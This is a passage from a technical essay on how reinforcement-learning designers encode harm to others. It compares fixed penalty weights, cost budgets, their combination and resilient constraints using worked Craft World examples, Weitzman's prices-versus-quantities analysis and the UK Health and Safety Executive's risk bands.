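The same budget can imply very different weights on harm. If Craft World had no option of waiting and returning the key took c steps instead of one, keeping the key would earn −24 and cause 98 units of harm, while returning it would earn −24 − c and cause 8. With a budget of 20, the agent would return the key in 13 episodes out of 15 whatever c is. Each return would take c steps and avoid 90 units of harm, so the implied weight would be c/90.

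Suppose a designer applies this budget at two sites. Returning the key takes one step at the first and 80 steps at the second, so the implied weights on harm are about 0.01 and 0.89. If the designer lowers the first budget to 8 and raises the second to 32, total harm stays at 40, but the two learning agents together save about 10.5 steps per episode. A fixed weight avoids this waste because it weighs harm equally at every site.

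The other agent at the second site could object, because it now suffers 32 units of harm instead of 20 and gains nothing from somebody else's better treatment at the first site. A designer who thinks everyone is entitled to the same protection will accept different weights on harm at the two sites, while one who wants the least total harm for a given sacrifice will not.

The weight on harm that a cost limit implies varies in the same way across the tasks that Spoor and colleagues measured with 25 fixed multipliers. When a simulated robot has to circle inside a safe area, tightening the limit reduces return sharply below about 20 and only slightly above it. For a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, return changes steeply with the cost limit below about 25, less steeply up to about 300 and steeply again above that. A designer who picks a limit of 25 because it is customary may therefore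 be giving harm a high weight in one task and a low weight in another.

Training may also miss the level of harm that a budget sets. Spoor and colleagues chose two limits for each of their eight tasks and compared three methods: a fixed multiplier picked for each limit from their sweep, the ordinary multiplier update, and PID control.

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
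|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 9 of 16 settings | 2 settings |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 settings | 7 settings |
| PID control | 9 of 16 settings | 6 settings |

In the remaining setting, a navigation task, all three methods exceeded the limit of 25. No update rule was consistently best, and the best one could change with the limit in the same task. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID gains, so their results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned controller would do. The results also raise the question of whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they want to meet.

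These results weaken the claim that a budget tells people how much harm to expect, but they also illustrate why stating a budget is useful. PID control produced an average cost of about 31 in that navigation task, and readers can tell that this is too high because the limit was 25.

### Eggs and vases

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* raises a different objection, using the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible, and so is knocking over a vase on the way across the room. A constraint that forbids all irreversible changes protects the vase but also rules out the omelette, however large the reward for making it. The paper therefore recommends a penalty with a fixed weight. The reward for an omelette can outweigh this penalty, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase cannot.

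A higher budget doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each broken object counts as one unit of harm, an omelette takes three eggs and earns 100 points, and walking around the vase loses two points. A budget of 0 prevents the omelette. A budget of 3 permits it, but also lets the agent break the vase to avoid losing two points when it only has to cross the room. With a weight of 10, the agent makes the omelette, for a net gain of 70 points, and walks around the vase.

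The designer could exempt eggs from the harm cost. According to the same paper, constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. Designers run into difficulty when they want a general rule to cover damage they haven't thought of, because such a rule also covers damage that is part of the job.

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to express safety requirements, but rejects the rule that an agent is safe as long as it can undo everything it does, because that rule also excludes good irreversible actions. So the omelette example is mainly an argument against strict limits on crude measures of harm.

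A fixed weight, by contrast, allows any amount of harm if the reward is large enough. With a penalty of ten points per broken object, an agent that can earn 1,000 points by smashing 50 vases will smash them, because the penalty is only 500 points. That may be acceptable if the owner of the vases is compensated. But if the harm is injury to pedestrians, many people would want a limit that no delivery bonus can override.

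Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument to requirements that can't be traded away. They think penalties may work better for soft preferences and for measures with no clear threshold. Harm to others can be of either kind. A limit fits a robot's distance from pedestrians, because once the robot is at a safe distance, moving further away makes nobody much safer. Every further loss of time or income leaves someone a little worse off, so a penalty fits those harms better.

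### When the cost of avoiding harm changes

A weight and a budget that produce the same behaviour today may produce different behaviour next year. In the version of Craft World without waiting, an agent with a weight of 0.5 on harm returns the key whenever c is less than 0.5 × 90 = 45. When c is above 45, it always leaves with the key.

With a budget of 20, the agent returns the key in 13 of 15 episodes at any c. If c is 1, this is too lenient, since in the other two episodes the agent saves a single step and the other agent loses 90 points. If c is 200, it may be too strict, because the agent spends an average of 173 steps per episode to prevent 78 units of harm. The weight gives more sensible results at both extremes, provided that 0.5 is the right value for a unit of harm. But the other agent can't rely on the weight to keep harm low. If c rises from 44 to 46, perhaps because someone moved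 a wall, harm jumps from 8 to 98.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). A regulator who wants firms to produce something of public value, such as cleaner air, can offer a price for each unit or order a fixed quantity. If the regulator knew the firms' costs, either method could achieve the same result. Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator has to set the price or quantity first and only the firms then learn the costs.

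Let q be the amount of harm avoided. Suppose that the cost of avoiding one more unit rises with q at a rate k, while the benefit of avoiding one more unit falls at a rate m. Costs then turn out to be higher than expected by a random amount θ per unit, with variance σ². Firms that face a price reduce q by θ/k. Firms that face a quantity don't change q at all. The ideal reduction is θ/(k + m), which lies between the two. Subtracting the expected loss under a price from the expected loss under a quantity gives the average advantage of the price:

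σ²(k − m)/(2k²).

So the price is better than the quantity when k is greater than m, and worse when k is less than m. If every unit of harm is equally bad, m is zero and a price produces the ideal response. If harm becomes much worse beyond some level, m is large there and it is safer to fix the quantity.

Weitzman wrote about planners and firms, so applying his condition to trained agents is an inference. In this analogy, the designer is the planner, the weight is the price, and the budget is the quantity. The training algorithm takes the place of the firms, because the amount of task reward lost by avoiding harm is found through training.

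Suppose c is equally likely to be 10 or 80, and the designer has to choose a weight or a budget before finding out which. If each unit of harm is as bad as losing half a step, a weight of 0.5 gives the best behaviour in both cases. The agent returns the key when c is 10, for a total loss of 10 + 4 = 14 including the harm, and keeps it when c is 80, for a loss of 49. The average loss is 31.5. Under any budget between 8 and 98, the average loss is 49.

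Suppose instead that the other agent can cover an average loss of up to 20 points per episode from its reserves but has to close down if it loses more. Closing down is as bad as losing 200 steps per episode. A budget of 20 prevents closure in both cases, with an average loss of 39 steps. With a weight of 0.5, the other agent closes down whenever c is 80, and the average loss is equivalent to 105 steps. A weight of 1 would prevent closure with an average loss of 45 steps, but it would fail if c rose above 90.

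The formula also assumes that how much an agent gives up to avoid harm is unrelated to how bad the harm is. But a delivery robot may lose more time by being careful on a crowded pavement, where a careless move can also hurt more people. A fixed weight would then allow more harm when harm is worst, which strengthens the case for a budget.

All of this depends on when c changes. Within one training problem, a budget acts like a single weight, because the agent avoids harm where doing so loses the least reward. Suppose c is 10 in half of the episodes and 80 in the other half. With a budget of 53, the agent returns the key when c is 10 and keeps it when c is 80, exactly as it would with a weight of 0.5.

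The budget and the weight give different results only when the mix of episodes changes. If c is 80 in 90% of episodes, average harm rises to 89 with the weight of 0.5. If the engineer retrains the agent with the budget of 53, average harm stays at 53, and the agent has to return the key in four-ninths of the episodes where c is 80.

Some people at risk may not accept Weitzman's condition, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A pedestrian may feel entitled to a certain level of safety whatever it costs the delivery company. On that view, the case for a budget doesn't depend on the shape of a damage curve, but the budget's size still needs some other justification.

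### Where a limit could come from

Researchers often set budgets by measuring the agents that the budgets will restrict. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) trained six simulated robots without a limit, then based each robot's budget on half the speed it reached after a million steps. The resulting limits included 103.12 for a four-legged robot and 20.14 for a humanoid. Roy and colleagues cite these experiments as an example of how hard it is to choose thresholds by intuition.

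Spoor and colleagues recommend limits for each of their tasks, choosing values from steep and flatter parts of the frontier, such as 20 and 150 for the circling robot. Both procedures are sensible ways to test an algorithm, but neither can justify an amount of harm. If regulators set limits at half the harm an unrestricted agent does, a more reckless agent would get a larger budget.

Safety regulators have more experience justifying such numbers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides the risk of death from an activity into three bands.

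| Yearly risk of death for one person | How the HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable except in unusual circumstances |
| Between that limit and about 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit for workers reflects the highest risk that substantial groups of British workers ordinarily accepted. The HSE set a limit ten times stricter for members of the public when someone imposes a risk on them in the wider interest of society. Both numbers are judgements, and the HSE describes them as guidelines. But they refer to the risk of death, which people understand and can compare with risks they already know.

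British law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit. Since a 1949 court decision about a coal mine, this has meant that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a machine exposes 1,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, and a guard would halve that risk. On average, the guard would prevent 0.05 deaths a year. In 2001 the HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £50,000 a year. A company can't refuse the guard just because it would cost £60,000 a year. The cost would have to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the HSE has not fixed a single ratio at which that happens.

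The HSE itself noted that the upper limits seldom determine what a company has to do. Activities near those limits usually cause so much public concern that other considerations matter more. Most risk reduction therefore comes from the second duty, which puts a price on harm.

Applying these limits to a learning agent would take several more steps. Someone who passes ten delivery robots a day has 3,650 encounters a year, so a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a risk of death of about 1 in 36.5 million per encounter. To confirm this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 110 million encounters without a death. The company would also have to show that its robots serve the wider interest of society. The HSE's figures concern death, so they don't help decide how long a robot may block a wheelchair or how many points the other agent in Craft World may lose.

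### A weight and a limit together

The British system combines a limit with a price, and a designer can do the same. The training problem becomes

maximise J_R − βJ_C subject to J_C ≤ d,

where β is a residual weight, which means a fixed weight that applies even when harm is within the budget. Its Lagrangian is

J_R − βJ_C − λ(J_C − d) = J_R − (β + λ)J_C + λd.

The effective weight on harm is therefore β + λ. If β alone keeps harm below the budget, λ falls to zero and the agent behaves like one with an ordinary caring coefficient. Otherwise, λ adds the extra weight needed to keep harm within the budget.

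With β = 0.5 and d = 20 in the version of Craft World without waiting, the agent always returns the key while c is below 45. Harm is 8, λ is zero and 12 units of the budget remain unused, because the residual weight stops the agent from using them up to save a single step. When c is above 45, the agent keeps the key in two episodes out of 15, harm is 20 and λ = c/90 − 0.5. Without the budget, harm would jump to 98.

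Combining a weight with a budget also handles the vase and the eggs better than either does alone. With a weight of 10 and a limit of five broken objects per episode, the agent makes the omelette without breaking the vase, and it can't smash 50 vases to earn 1,000 points.

The designer now has to defend two numbers, but each has a narrower purpose. The residual weight should reflect how bad a unit of harm is in ordinary conditions, perhaps with a margin in favour of the people at risk, as in British law. The budget marks the level of harm that would be unacceptable even if avoiding it required a large sacrifice. If the multiplier rises above zero, the residual weight alone no longer keeps harm within the budget, and someone should find out what has changed.

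However, the budget still has its usual weaknesses. When c is 200, the combined method makes the agent use an average of 173 steps per episode to prevent 78 units of harm. Capping the multiplier would limit how high the effective weight could go, much as some emissions-trading schemes set both a minimum and a maximum price, but harm could then exceed the budget.

### Limits that relax at a stated cost

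In 2023, Hounie and colleagues introduced a more gradual compromise called resilient constrained learning. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which applies the method to forecasting errors, explains that a limit may be too strict for any model to meet, and that developers can't easily predict the effect of tightening or loosening it. The method therefore lets training loosen the limit but penalizes the loosening.

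For a harm budget, the problem becomes

maximise J_R − h(u) subject to J_C ≤ d + u, with u ≥ 0.

Here u is the amount by which the algorithm relaxes the budget, and h(u) is the penalty for relaxing it, which typically rises at an increasing rate as u grows. Training increases u until the reward from one more unit of harm equals the added penalty for one more unit of relaxation. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) works through the quadratic case, h(u) = (a/2)u², where a is a number the designer chooses. Then u = λ/a, where λ is the multiplier. A high multiplier means that keeping to the budget gives up a lot of reward, so the algorithm relaxes the budget further.

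This requires only a small change to the primal-dual loop. The multiplier now responds to harm above the relaxed budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − λ/a)).

The last term pulls λ back towards zero. Müller and colleagues similarly shrink their multiplier to damp its oscillations and accept the small shift in the solution as a side effect, whereas resilient learning includes the term in order to shift the solution.

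An impossible budget no longer drives the multiplier to infinity. In the earlier example with a baseline of −20 and a budget of 3, even waiting causes too much harm. With a = 0.02, the algorithm relaxes the budget by 10 units, λ settles at 0.2 and the agent returns the key, causing 13 units of harm. The designer can see from u how far the agent exceeds the original budget.

The next table compares average harm under all four rules in Craft World without waiting. The combined rule uses a weight of 0.5 and a budget of 20, and the resilient budget starts at 20 with a = 0.02.

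| Steps needed to return the key | Weight of 0.5 | Budget of 20 | Both together | Resilient budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 20.6 |
| 40 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 42.2 |
| 80 | 98 | 20 | 20 | 64.4 |
| 200 | 98 | 20 | 20 | 98 |

Under the resilient budget, harm rises gradually as returning the key takes more steps, instead of jumping at 45 steps as it does under the fixed weight. Above about 140 steps, the agent always keeps the key. This is a serious defect if the requirement is non-negotiable, because training relaxes the limit without anyone's approval. Training does at least record how far it relaxed the limit, whereas a developer who quietly lowers a weight may leave no record.

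The designer still has to choose a, which brings back Weitzman's condition. With a fixed weight, every unit of harm is equally bad. With a strict budget, harm carries no penalty up to the limit, and no reward can justify exceeding it. With the quadratic penalty, each unit above d is worse than the one before by the amount a. A designer who knew how the badness of harm grows could write that curve into h and would need neither a weight nor a strict limit. Few designers know it, but they may find it easier to say roughly where harm becomes intolerable, which is all a budget requires, than to describe the whole curve.
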